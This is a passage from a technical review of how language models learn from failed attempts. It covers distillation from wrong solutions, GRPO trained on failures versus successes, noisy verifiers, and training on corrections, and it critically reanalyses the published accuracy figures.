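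Li and colleagues first trained one adapter on the wrong solutions and froze it. They then trained a second adapter on the right ones, together with an integration unit in each layer that mixes the two adapters' outputs. The unit can give the first adapter a weight between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can add or subtract what that adapter learned, depending on the text so far. On average, the weight was positive near the start of a solution and negative later. Li and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions help set the overall direction, while their detailed steps show the model what to avoid.

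Accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems was:

| Training of LLaMA-7B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions | 3.88 |
| GPT-3.5's right solutions | 5.29 |
| Right and wrong solutions mixed | 3.03 |
| Right solutions, with an unlikelihood penalty on wrong ones | 4.96 |
| Two adapters and integration unit | 6.81 |

The advertised gain of about 75% is a rise from 3.88% to 6.81%, which is less than three percentage points. Nearly half of that rise came from replacing the dataset's solutions with GPT-3.5's correct ones. The method scored 1.5 points higher than training on those correct solutions alone.

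Even those 1.5 points came only in small part from the wrong solutions. When Li and colleagues trained the same architecture only on right solutions, it scored 6.58%, so the wrong solutions added 0.23 points, or about a dozen problems out of 5,000. On four tests of easier, school-level mathematics, the two-adapter model did better than a model trained only on right solutions on two and slightly worse on the other two.

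The paper's main argument for using wrong solutions is that they teach different skills from right ones. A model trained only on right solutions solved 253 test problems and one trained only on wrong solutions solved 166, but they solved only 29 of the same problems. The comparison lacks a control, such as two models trained on separate samples of right solutions. Those models might overlap just as little, because a model that solves one problem in twenty may solve many of them partly by luck. The overlap of 29 is more than three times the roughly 8 expected if the two sets of solved problems were unrelated.

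### Finding the steps that went wrong

In *Beyond Imitation*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the words that separate a right solution from a wrong one. When GPT-3.5 got a reasoning problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and had it write a new solution. When it got one right, they prompted it with examples of mistakes to write a similar but wrong version. An edit-distance algorithm, which finds the fewest changes that turn one text into another, marked where the two versions differed. On average, the differences made up 4.7% of the text. In one problem about phone chargers left on a floor, the number of silver chargers was three in the right solution and two in the wrong one.

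The student first trains on the right solutions, including the corrected ones. Training then raises the probability of the differing words in the right version, lowers it for those in the wrong version and ignores everything the two share. With LLaMA2-7B as the student, accuracy averaged over five tests was:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Right solutions | 41.8 |
| Right solutions, repeated to match the amount of data | 42.8 |
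| Right and wrong solutions, with the wrong ones labelled as such | 43.8 |
| Right and corrected solutions, without the word-level stage | 44.3 |
| Full method | 46.5 |

The word-level stage added 2.2 points, and most of this probably came from the right solutions. Dai and colleagues gave words from wrong solutions a fortieth of the weight of words from right ones, and accuracy fell further when they left out the words from right solutions than when they left out those from wrong ones. They conclude that the student learns more from logical errors than from errors of knowledge or calculation, but the averages were 44.9%, 44.6% and 44.5%, too close to support much of a ranking.

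A large teacher's mistakes may also be poor negative examples for a small student. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *QCRD*, point out that such mistakes are few, and that a large model's wrong explanation may still be better than anything the student can write. They instead used explanations from an earlier version of the student, sampled with settings that make its output more erratic.

QCRD stops penalizing the student for a bad explanation once its loss on that explanation reaches 3, which for a single word means a probability of about 0.05. A separately trained judge also reduces the penalty on explanations that look good, because they come from earlier versions of the student, which improve during training. A 220-million-parameter student trained with QCRD solved 69.0% of arithmetic word problems, compared with 65.5% for an earlier distillation method. On three other tests, its accuracy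 was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher. QCRD also gives the student several good explanations per question, so the negative examples may account for only part of these gains.

### Penalising a strong teacher's failed attempts

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used the same idea with a much stronger teacher and a student already trained for mathematics. Their data came from a public collection of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), first fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 78,000 right solutions. It then makes one pass over 53,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, with the loss

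loss = −log p(w) / |w| + α × log p(l) / |l|

Here w is the right solution, l is the wrong one, and |w| and |l| are their lengths in tokens. If α is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning on right solutions.

Unlike DPO's loss, this one has no term that weakens the push once the gap between the two solutions is wide, and no reference model to keep the student close to where it started. Xu and colleagues left both out because restraining the student more strongly in DPO made training steadier but lowered the best score. However, an unbounded penalty on log p can make the student collapse. With α at 1, the student improved quickly at a high learning rate and then collapsed, but training at the same learning rate stayed stable with α at 0.8.

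The student averaged 41.9% on five tests after three passes over the right solutions. Adding DPO raised this to 47.2%, and adding REDI raised it to 48.3%. But two more passes of fine-tuning on right solutions alone gave 45.8%, so much of the apparent gain didn't require wrong solutions. Starting from that stronger student, REDI reached 49.5%, a gain of 3.7 points.

The wrong solutions seem to be responsible for that gain. Fine-tuning on right solutions had levelled off after about five passes, and REDI hardly improved on its starting point with α at 0.2 but scored best with α at 0.8. REDI also did not make the student's solutions noticeably less varied. The share of problems the student solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and slipped from 95.6% to 95.0% on MATH-500.

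Xu and colleagues tuned their settings on MATH-500, one of the five tests, and reported the best saved version of each model in the comparison with DPO. Both choices may make the results look better than they should. Some of the wrong solutions may also be correct, because a solution counted as wrong if either a program or a language model rejected it. The student could therefore learn to avoid correct answers written in an unusual format.

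The probabilities of both right and wrong solutions fell during REDI training, even as accuracy rose. Razin and colleagues described this effect as likelihood displacement, and here it appears to have been harmless.

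## Do models trained by trial and error learn more from failures or from successes?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on both its right and wrong attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the coat problem, the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. Researchers can measure what successes or failures contribute on their own by deleting the other kind before updating the model.

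In theory, it should hardly matter whether the researcher deletes the successes or the failures, because with unlimited fresh attempts both kinds of training would push the model in the same direction. Training on successes alone gives right attempts an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0, while training on failures alone gives them 0 and −1. The second pair is the first minus 1, and subtracting a constant from every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, because a model cannot make all of its attempts more likely at once.

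Real groups are small, though, and individual updates differ a lot. Suppose the next word can be one of two right words, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, or a wrong word with a probability of 0.6. If the model picks the first right word, reinforcing it raises its logit by 0.7 and lowers the second right word's by 0.1 and the wrong word's by 0.6. If the model picks the wrong word, penalising it raises the logits of both right words, by 0.3 and 0.1. Over many updates, training on successes tends to favour whichever right answer the model found first. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of GRPO and found that the right answer with the highest starting probability eventually replaces all the other right answers.

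### Training on one kind at a time

Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained it on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem, and measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled attempts at a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

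Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the coat problem, with three right attempts out of eight, this gives 0.375 for one attempt, 0.64 for two and 0.93 for four. A high score at large k shows that the model can still find a right answer somewhere among its attempts, even if it rarely gives that answer first.

They drew 256 attempts at each test problem. The scores in percent were:

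| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@16 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On a single attempt at MATH, all the trained models scored within 2.5 points of each other, but larger differences appeared with repeated attempts. After training on successes alone, the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts (Pass@256) than it had before any training, so it had lost solutions it could once find. It fell behind the untrained model after only four attempts. GRPO lowered Pass@256 by 1.4 points, and training on failures alone did not lower it. The AIME results show the same pattern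 but are less reliable, because the competition has only 30 problems and the ten-point gap between successes and failures at Pass@256 amounts to three of them.

The models' entropy followed the same pattern, dropping quickly during training on successes, staying near its original level during training on failures, and falling gradually under GRPO. Training on failures also slows by itself, because a problem that the model always gets right produces no wrong attempts to penalise.

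In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. With thinking on, the model already solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. With thinking off, training on failures alone brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. This supports their view that penalties mostly bring out abilities a model already has, so the results may not carry over to a model with weaker knowledge. The first version of the paper tested only Qwen models, and the NeurIPS version adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

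The variant that also reinforces successes, at a tenth of the weight given to failures, avoided the decline that comes after hundreds of updates on failures alone, and it scored best or nearly best in most columns of the table. Zhu and colleagues conclude that long training probably needs some reinforcement of successes, and they suggest training on failures alone as a warm-up.

### Other subjects and distracting prompts

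Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained on about 40,000 mathematics questions and tested four things: competition mathematics, a sample of the training problems, a group of "out-of-domain" tests, and competition problems with distracting material added to the prompt. Scores in percent were:

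| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Training problems | Out-of-domain tests | Distracting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 28.8 | 54.5 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| | Both kinds | 36.4 | 60.7 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| | Failures only | 35.0 | 58.1 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| | Successes only | 34.0 | 59.3 | 44.1 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | None | 55.3 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 42.6 |
| | Both kinds | 54.4 | 72.5 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
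| | Failures only | 54.9 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| | Successes only | 49.2 | 68.8 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

Training on both successes and failures fitted the training problems best. Training on failures alone matched or beat it on the out-of-domain tests and did best when the prompt contained distractions. Mu and colleagues conclude that successes help a model fit its training data and failures help it generalise.

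The averages make the evidence for generalisation look stronger than it is. Two of the four out-of-domain tests, AIME 2025 and a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, are also mathematics. On the third, GPQA, the smaller model scored between 16% and 20% however it was trained, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Almost all of its advantage from training on failures came from the fourth test, a set of science and technology questions, where it scored 54.4% after training on failures and 49.8% after training on both failures and successes.

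Mu and colleagues then trained for longer, in three stages that each allowed longer solutions than the last. Averaged over ten tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% after training only on failures and 47.5% after training on both failures and successes. It scored 49.6% after two stages on failures and a third on both, a schedule that resembles the warm-up Zhu and colleagues proposed.

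These longer runs did not show the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw, possibly because the two teams trained on failures differently. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong attempt the same penalty. Mu and colleagues calculated the usual GRPO advantages before deleting the right attempts, so a wrong attempt's penalty still depended on how many attempts in its group were right. In a group of eight, the penalty is 0.38 with one right attempt, 2.65 with seven and zero with none. The model therefore received little or no penalty on problems it could not yet solve.

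### The case for successes

There are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so ruling out one wrong solution should teach a model little. Mu and colleagues also cite two studies of reinforcement learning outside language models that got better results by ignoring poor actions and reinforcing only good ones.

For language models, the main contrary result comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They found that repeated rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct attempts and then samples again, was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring problems where every attempt fails, not to the way it scales rewards.

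This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because they measured average accuracy, which corresponds to Pass@1. On that measure, training on successes alone also worked well for Zhu and colleagues, producing 10.9 of the 13.1 points that GRPO gained on MATH. The large gap in their experiment appeared when the model had several attempts at a problem, which average accuracy does not capture.

Two earlier studies found benefits from wrong answers that models had generated themselves. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a model's own right solutions made a given set of problems twice as useful for training. Adding its wrong solutions, with credit assigned to individual steps, made the set eight times as useful. In their work on preference training, discussed earlier, Tajwar and colleagues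 (2024) found that penalties move probability onto a few good responses faster than imitation does. Zhu and colleagues measured a different benefit, keeping many solutions available.

The starting model also matters. Training on successes alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 10.9 points, but it lowered the AIME 2024 score of the 7-billion-parameter model in the other study from 55.3% to 49.2%. That model had already learned from many good solutions, so training on more of them may have narrowed its range without teaching it anything new.

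Whether to emphasise failures or successes therefore depends on how people will use the model. The choice makes little difference in most of these experiments if a user gets a single answer, but weighting failures heavily has a clear advantage if a system can generate many attempts and check them.

### Right steps in wrong attempts

Penalising a failed attempt also penalises its right steps. One wrong coat attempt made the cut from $80 to $60 and stopped there, but the three right attempts contain the same step. Under GRPO, the step gets a push of +1.29 from each right attempt and −0.77 from the wrong one, about +3.1 in total. With failures only, the direct push is −0.77. If successes count for +0.1 and failures for −1, it is −0.7. The penalties on the other four wrong attempts, which began differently, push the step back up, but only indirectly.

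Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, reduce the penalty on the parts of a failed attempt that resemble successful ones. Their method works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. For each problem, it does the following:

1. It collects the hidden states from the right attempts and finds the few directions along which they mostly vary.
2. It splits the hidden state of each token in a wrong attempt into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder.
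3. It gives the token a weight between a set minimum and 1, according to how large the remainder is compared with other tokens in the group.
4. It multiplies the token's penalty by this weight.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the right attempts varied only in the first. A token at (3, 1) would have a remainder of 1 and a small penalty, while a token at (1, 3) would have a remainder of 3 and a large penalty.

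Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 42.9% before training, 53.1% with GRPO, 52.1% with successes weighted at 0.1, and 57.0% with ResRL. The paper's reported 9.4% improvement over the weighted method is relative, and equals 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 1.1 points for a smaller model and 2.8 points for a larger one. ResRL didn't improve Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500, which was 77.8% both before and after training.

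The remainder measures how unusual a token is, not whether it is wrong. If a failed attempt begins with a correct idea that none of the successful attempts used, ResRL gives that idea close to the full penalty. A wrong step that closely resembles a right one may get only a small penalty, although such errors are often the most worth correcting.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, leave the credit-assignment problem alone and focus on lost diversity. Like GRPO, their method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. With rewards of +1 and −1, the advantage is

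A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + δ²) − 1 if the attempt is wrong

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + δ²) if it is right

where r is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a constant that keeps the advantages from becoming too large. With δ set to 1 for illustration, three right attempts out of eight each get +0.90, and the wrong ones get −1.54. If only one attempt is right, it gets +1.46. If seven are right, each gets just +0.21, and if all eight are right, they get nothing. Training therefore reinforces rare solutions strongly and stops reinforcing common ones.

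On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.2% at Pass@1 (one attempt per problem) with AGPO and 76.2% with GRPO. At Pass@256, AGPO scored 96.6%, almost the same as the model's 96.7% before this training, while GRPO fell to 94.7%. On AIME 2024, AGPO led GRPO by 1.7 points at Pass@1 and 3.5 points at Pass@256, or about half a problem and one problem. The online retailer JD, where some of the researchers work, used AGPO to train a model that judges whether advertisements match a search. Among the products the model rated fully relevant, the share people had labelled irrelevant fell from 7.2% to 5.4% with AGPO and to 5.8% with GRPO.

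### When every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group fails, AGPO gives each one a penalty of −1, while GRPO makes no update. On a problem that the model almost never solves, GRPO therefore amounts to guessing until one attempt succeeds. *BaNEL* (Lee, Amos and Fanti, 2025) points out that penalising every attempt equally is not much better. The average update is zero, for the same reason that a constant shift in the advantages has no effect. The model changes only because of random imbalances in small samples, and after enough of these changes it loses what it learned before.

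Their method, Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning (BaNEL), uses the failures to decide which attempts are worth checking. It suits tasks where checking is expensive, such as testing a candidate drug in a laboratory:

1. The model makes a batch of attempts, and the verifier rejects them all.
2. A second model trains on the failures as ordinary text, for as many passes as the developer can afford. This uses computation but no further checks.
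3. The original model generates many new candidates. For each one, the method divides the probability under the original model by the probability under the failure model.
4. It discards the candidates with the lowest ratios, which look most like earlier failures, and sends only the rest to the verifier.
5. The new failures train the next failure model, and the cycle repeats. Candidates must pass the filters from all earlier rounds.

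Hamdan and Yuret's two adapters use a similar ratio to choose among answers, but here the ratio is used to filter attempts before anyone knows whether they are right. The filter never directly lowers the probability of a failed text, as a penalty would, and this helps preserve the model's other knowledge.

The benefit depends on how many good candidates the filter throws away by mistake. If the original success rate is s, the filter rejects a share P of candidates, and the rejected ones would have succeeded at a rate of s_R, the new success rate is

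(s − P × s_R) / (1 − P)

Suppose the success rate s is 0.04% and the filter rejects 90% of candidates. If none of the rejected candidates would have succeeded, the success rate among the rest is 0.4%, ten times as high. If the rejected candidates would have succeeded half as often as the average candidate, it is 0.22%. If they would have succeeded just as often as the average candidate, it stays at 0.04%.

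In *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems*, Lee and Fanti (2025) test a training method called BaNEL. In one test, a small model had to find addition problems that another small model would get wrong, and at first it succeeded about 0.04% of the time. The researchers allowed at most 7,500 checks and removed every success from the training data. BaNEL raised the success rate 278-fold on average over five runs, to roughly 11%. The trained model had found that the other model was weak on numbers that begin with zero and sums that require carrying a digit. The researchers then used these patterns to write a simple rule, which succeeded almost every time.

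They also tested a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on grade-school math problems that it nearly always failed. BaNEL improved the success rate on most of the problems and needed fewer checks than Random Network Distillation, an older method that rewards a model for trying unfamiliar things. However, both tasks are easy for larger models, and the failures in the addition task had a very regular structure. On a hard research problem, failed attempts may have little in common, and a model of past failures would be little help in choosing what to try next. Training a new model in every round also takes a lot of computation, so the method makes sense mainly where checking costs more than computing.

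### When the verifier is wrong

Every method so far relies on the verifier to tell failures from successes. Rad and colleagues analysed what happens when it makes mistakes. Let TPR be the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Their key quantity is

J = TPR − FPR

A verifier that accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. On average, right attempts then earn 0.7 more reward than wrong ones. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

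−η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other term is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer, and noise in the verifier only slows learning down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards by different amounts. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the analysis predicted.

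Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one such set of wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong answers gave 8.5% to 10% lower accuracy than training on right ones, and did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required format. Training on random numbers as answers left the model worse than before training.

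Smaller amounts of noise also lowered accuracy, by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was more than 3% lower, and five algorithms designed to stabilise training or correct for noise did no better than plain GRPO. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that had errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

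The two results fit together if J is calculated separately for each problem. Random verifier errors lower J by a similar amount on every problem, so it can stay positive. A wrong reference answer makes the verifier repeat the same errors on one problem. If the answer key for the coat problem said 80, the verifier would accept three of the five wrong attempts and none of the three right ones, giving a J of −0.6. The average J over the dataset could still be positive, but the model would learn the wrong answer to this problem. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were particularly harmful because the same kind of model had written them, so they were mistakes the model being trained was already likely to make.

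When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, penalties on other problems can keep the model from learning them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each, as well as the correct one. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, because the verifier rejected each of those answers on the other 63 problems and the penalties carried over. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of the increase. The result also depended on the learning rate, and it may not hold for large models.

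### Trusting only the rejections

Many verifiers are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on untested cases. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for attempts by Qwen3-4B. Among programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one benchmark, 24% on another and 65% on a third. When the model judged its own answers to olympiad problems, about 96% of its rejections were correct, but it rejected only 12.5% of the wrong answers.

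Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) therefore never reinforces accepted attempts and uses them only to scale the penalty on each rejected one. The penalty comes from negative preference optimization and shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely. NOPO multiplies it by the share of the group that passed, which would be 3/8 in the coat problem. If no attempt passed, the factor is zero, because the penalty would have no known alternative to push the model towards.

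Averaged over five tests of code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score at Pass@16 was 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO, 50.7% with successes weighted at 0.1, and 52.9% with NOPO. On programming problems from CodeContests, the scores in percent changed with the number of attempts as follows:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
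| GRPO | 37.2 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Successes weighted at 0.1 | 22.4 | 37.0 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

On a single attempt, GRPO scored more than ten points higher than NOPO, even though it reinforced some wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. The theory of Rad and colleagues helps explain why GRPO did so well. The public tests on CodeContests accepted every right program and rejected 91% of the wrong ones, so J was about 0.91. It was only about 0.35 for the logic puzzles and 0.12 for the olympiad problems, where the verifier missed most errors. Distrusting passes should matter most when J is low, but on the olympiad problems NOPO also has few rejections to learn from. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat NOPO only on the olympiad problems.

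NOPO's gains at large k are also harder to use than those of methods trained with a complete verifier. A model that solves two-thirds of problems in 512 attempts is useful if something can pick out the right attempt, but NOPO is meant for tasks where no available check can do that reliably. The public tests would rule out some wrong programs but not all of them.

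## Does it help to show a model the correction, or the reason it failed?

Penalizing a wrong answer does not show the model the right one, whereas training on a correction does, because the text continues from the mistake to a right answer. Feedback such as an error message contains less information, but it may be enough for the model to work out the correction itself.

### A mistake followed by its correction

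People who notice a mistake while writing usually delete it, so ordinary text has few examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding such examples helps. They trained models from scratch on school-level math problems generated by a program, which let them insert errors and corrections without any mislabelling. Each solution step names a quantity, such as the number of film studios at a school, and computes it from quantities already known.

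On these problems, models most often go wrong by starting on a quantity that they cannot compute yet, and the inserted errors imitate this mistake. At the start of each step, with probability p, the program adds the name of a quantity that is not ready, followed by the marker BACK. It then draws again, so several errors can come before one correct step. When p is 0.5, half the steps begin with an error, and the solution has an average of one error per step. A coat solution in this style might start on the final price, write BACK because the reduced price is still unknown, and then compute the reduced price.

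All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that trained on errors saw fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On one set of test problems that needed 23, accuracy in percent was:

| Chance of an inserted error | Errors included in the loss | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
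| 0.5 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

Masking leaves the wrong tokens out of the loss, so the model is given them as context but is not trained to produce them. On this test, masking raised accuracy by two to four points at the lower error rates. Averaged over all the tests, it changed accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points at error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it is unnecessary.

The models also made few errors like those in their training text. With p at 0.2, they wrote BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. With p at 0.5, they wrote it two to four times per problem, and masking reduced that number.

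### Why scattered errors do little harm

Suppose two next steps are valid and eight are not, and half of the training steps begin with an error chosen at random. A model that fits this text perfectly gives each valid step a probability of 0.25 and each invalid one 0.0625, so it never makes a mistake if it always takes the most probable step. Developers often sample at a low temperature, which makes the more probable steps even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which here cuts the chance of an error from 50% to 20%.

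The argument fails if the errors are all alike, as with the coat attempts that end at 80. If a single misconception accounted for the whole 0.5 probability, it would be twice as likely as either valid step, and the model would usually make the mistake first and then correct it.

A model trained only on correct solutions still shows some sign of its mistakes in its internal state. After such a model started on a quantity it could not yet compute, a simple classifier applied to that state detected the mistake about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues used such classifiers to stop the model and have it sample the step again, but this raised accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. Training on errors and corrections instead raised it to 95%.

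Ye and colleagues took a model that had learned only from correct solutions and tried to teach it to correct mistakes by fine-tuning it on corrected errors with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and it fell with the smallest adapters. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it took as much training text as the original training. They suspect that a small adapter cannot change the model's internal computation enough for it to recover from mistakes.

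Good corrected errors are hard to collect outside a synthetic setting, so the experiments also included a crude substitute. It inserts a random later step of a correct solution as the "error" and then continues with the proper step. This worked nearly as well as the carefully made errors and requires no understanding of the solution. However, every error in these experiments was of one kind and was corrected immediately, whereas real mistakes often go unnoticed for many steps.

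### Masking the mistake

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover from its own failures. They sample eight attempts at each of 3,000 math problems, cut each failed attempt off halfway, and have the model continue from that point five times. They then fine-tune it only on the continuations that reach the right answer, masking the failed half from the loss but keeping it as context.

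Masking is a sensible precaution here because the errors are ones the model tends to make, so they are less scattered than randomly inserted ones. Masking is also easier, because the failed half is a single block, while in Ye and colleagues' text errors and corrections alternate.

Chen and colleagues compared Reflective Recovery with rejection sampling, using 6,000 solutions for each method. With a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 30.0% before training, 34.7% after rejection sampling and 37.5% after Reflective Recovery. On the Minerva test, Reflective Recovery raised accuracy from 37.6% to 47.8%, the gain highlighted in the abstract. Rejection sampling reached 46.7%, so most of that gain came from fine-tuning itself. Averaged over seven tests, Reflective Recovery scored 1.4 points higher than rejection sampling at both 7 and 14 billion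 parameters.

Part of this lead may not come from learning to recover. Recovery examples can come only from problems that the model sometimes fails, while rejection sampling favours problems it already solves. The method also does not check that the first half of a failed attempt contains a mistake. Cutting failed attempts at three-quarters of their length, which should include more mistakes, raised the 2024 AIME score from 56.7% to 60.0% but lowered scores on five of the other six tests.

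### Corrections from a stronger model

A stronger model can write the correction instead, as in LEMA (2023) and LEMMA (2025), which pair a student's wrong reasoning with a correction or a reflection on the error. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) argue in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* that such methods treat all errors alike and that their corrections follow a style of reasoning the student cannot reproduce.

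Their own method first samples several attempts at each problem and computes two numbers. The error rate is the share of attempts that are wrong, and the consistency is the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer. These determine what the teacher should write:

- A problem with an error rate of at least 0.6 and a consistency of at least 0.8 is "stubborn". The teacher attacks the misconception from several angles.
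- With the same error rate but lower consistency, the problem is "inconsistent", and the teacher supplies a complete method.
- With an error rate below 0.6, it is "sporadic". The teacher keeps the correct part of the attempt and makes the smallest possible repair.

The coat problem has an error rate of 0.625 and a consistency of 0.6, so it counts as inconsistent, even though most of its errors come from the same misconception. If one more of the wrong attempts had ended at 80, it would count as stubborn. With only eight attempts, a single random draw can change the lesson.

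The teacher writes several corrections, and the method keeps the one whose first eight sentences after the error have the highest average log probability under the student. The reasoning is that starting to recover from the mistake is the hard part, and the remaining steps become likely once the student has done so. In 90% of the training examples, the student sees the wrong attempt and learns to produce the diagnosis and the repaired solution. In the rest, it sees only the problem. Zhu and colleagues report that this method had the best average accuracy of those they compared, on five math tests with two student models.

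A correction can also show when to change methods. In *Agentic-R1* (Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), one teacher reasons in text and the other writes and runs code. If the first teacher fails and the second succeeds, the training text joins the two solutions with a sentence such as "Wait, using text reasoning is too tedious". It also joins them if both succeed.

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 82.2% on one set of competition problems after training on the joined solutions, compared with 50.8% after training on each teacher's solutions separately. But it had scored 84.8% before any of this training, so joining the solutions mainly prevented damage. The student's average across the five tests was 63.1% before training and 62.8% after. It rose to 67.4% only when Du and colleagues added a second round, which used the student's own attempts with a teacher's verification or correction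 appended.

### A stronger model's failed attempts

When even the strong model fails, there is no correction to copy, but its failed solution can still be useful to criticise. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a hard problem and a stronger model's failed solution, and asked it to find the errors and solve the problem. It succeeded more often than when given the problem alone. Its own failed solutions helped much less, and a weaker model's made it do worse.

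One possible reason is that the stronger model's solutions stayed sound for longer before going wrong, according to a verifier that scores individual steps. Shuffling the failed solution, or showing only its final answer, reduced accuracy below the level without any help. Bi and colleagues conclude that the sound beginning and the error both help.

A deployed model will not have a failed expert solution to read, so ReflectRL gradually removes it during training. In each group of RLVR attempts, some include the failed solution in the prompt and the others include only the problem. The share with the failed solution falls to zero along a cosine curve. If four of eight attempts had it at first, two would have it halfway through the decline. Training compares all the attempts in a group, so a correct attempt with the failed solution earns a positive advantage when those without it fail.

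Adding ReflectRL to GRPO raised the average on six mathematics tests from 37.0% to 42.4%. More than half of the gain came from Minerva, where accuracy rose from 19.1% to 37.5%, while MATH-500 stayed at 77.2%. On three tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 20.9% to 40.0%. However, the model trained with GRPO alone scored only 22.5% on ARC's science questions. Most of these have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. ReflectRL may therefore have improved the format of the model's answers more than its knowledge of science.

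### Letting the model correct itself

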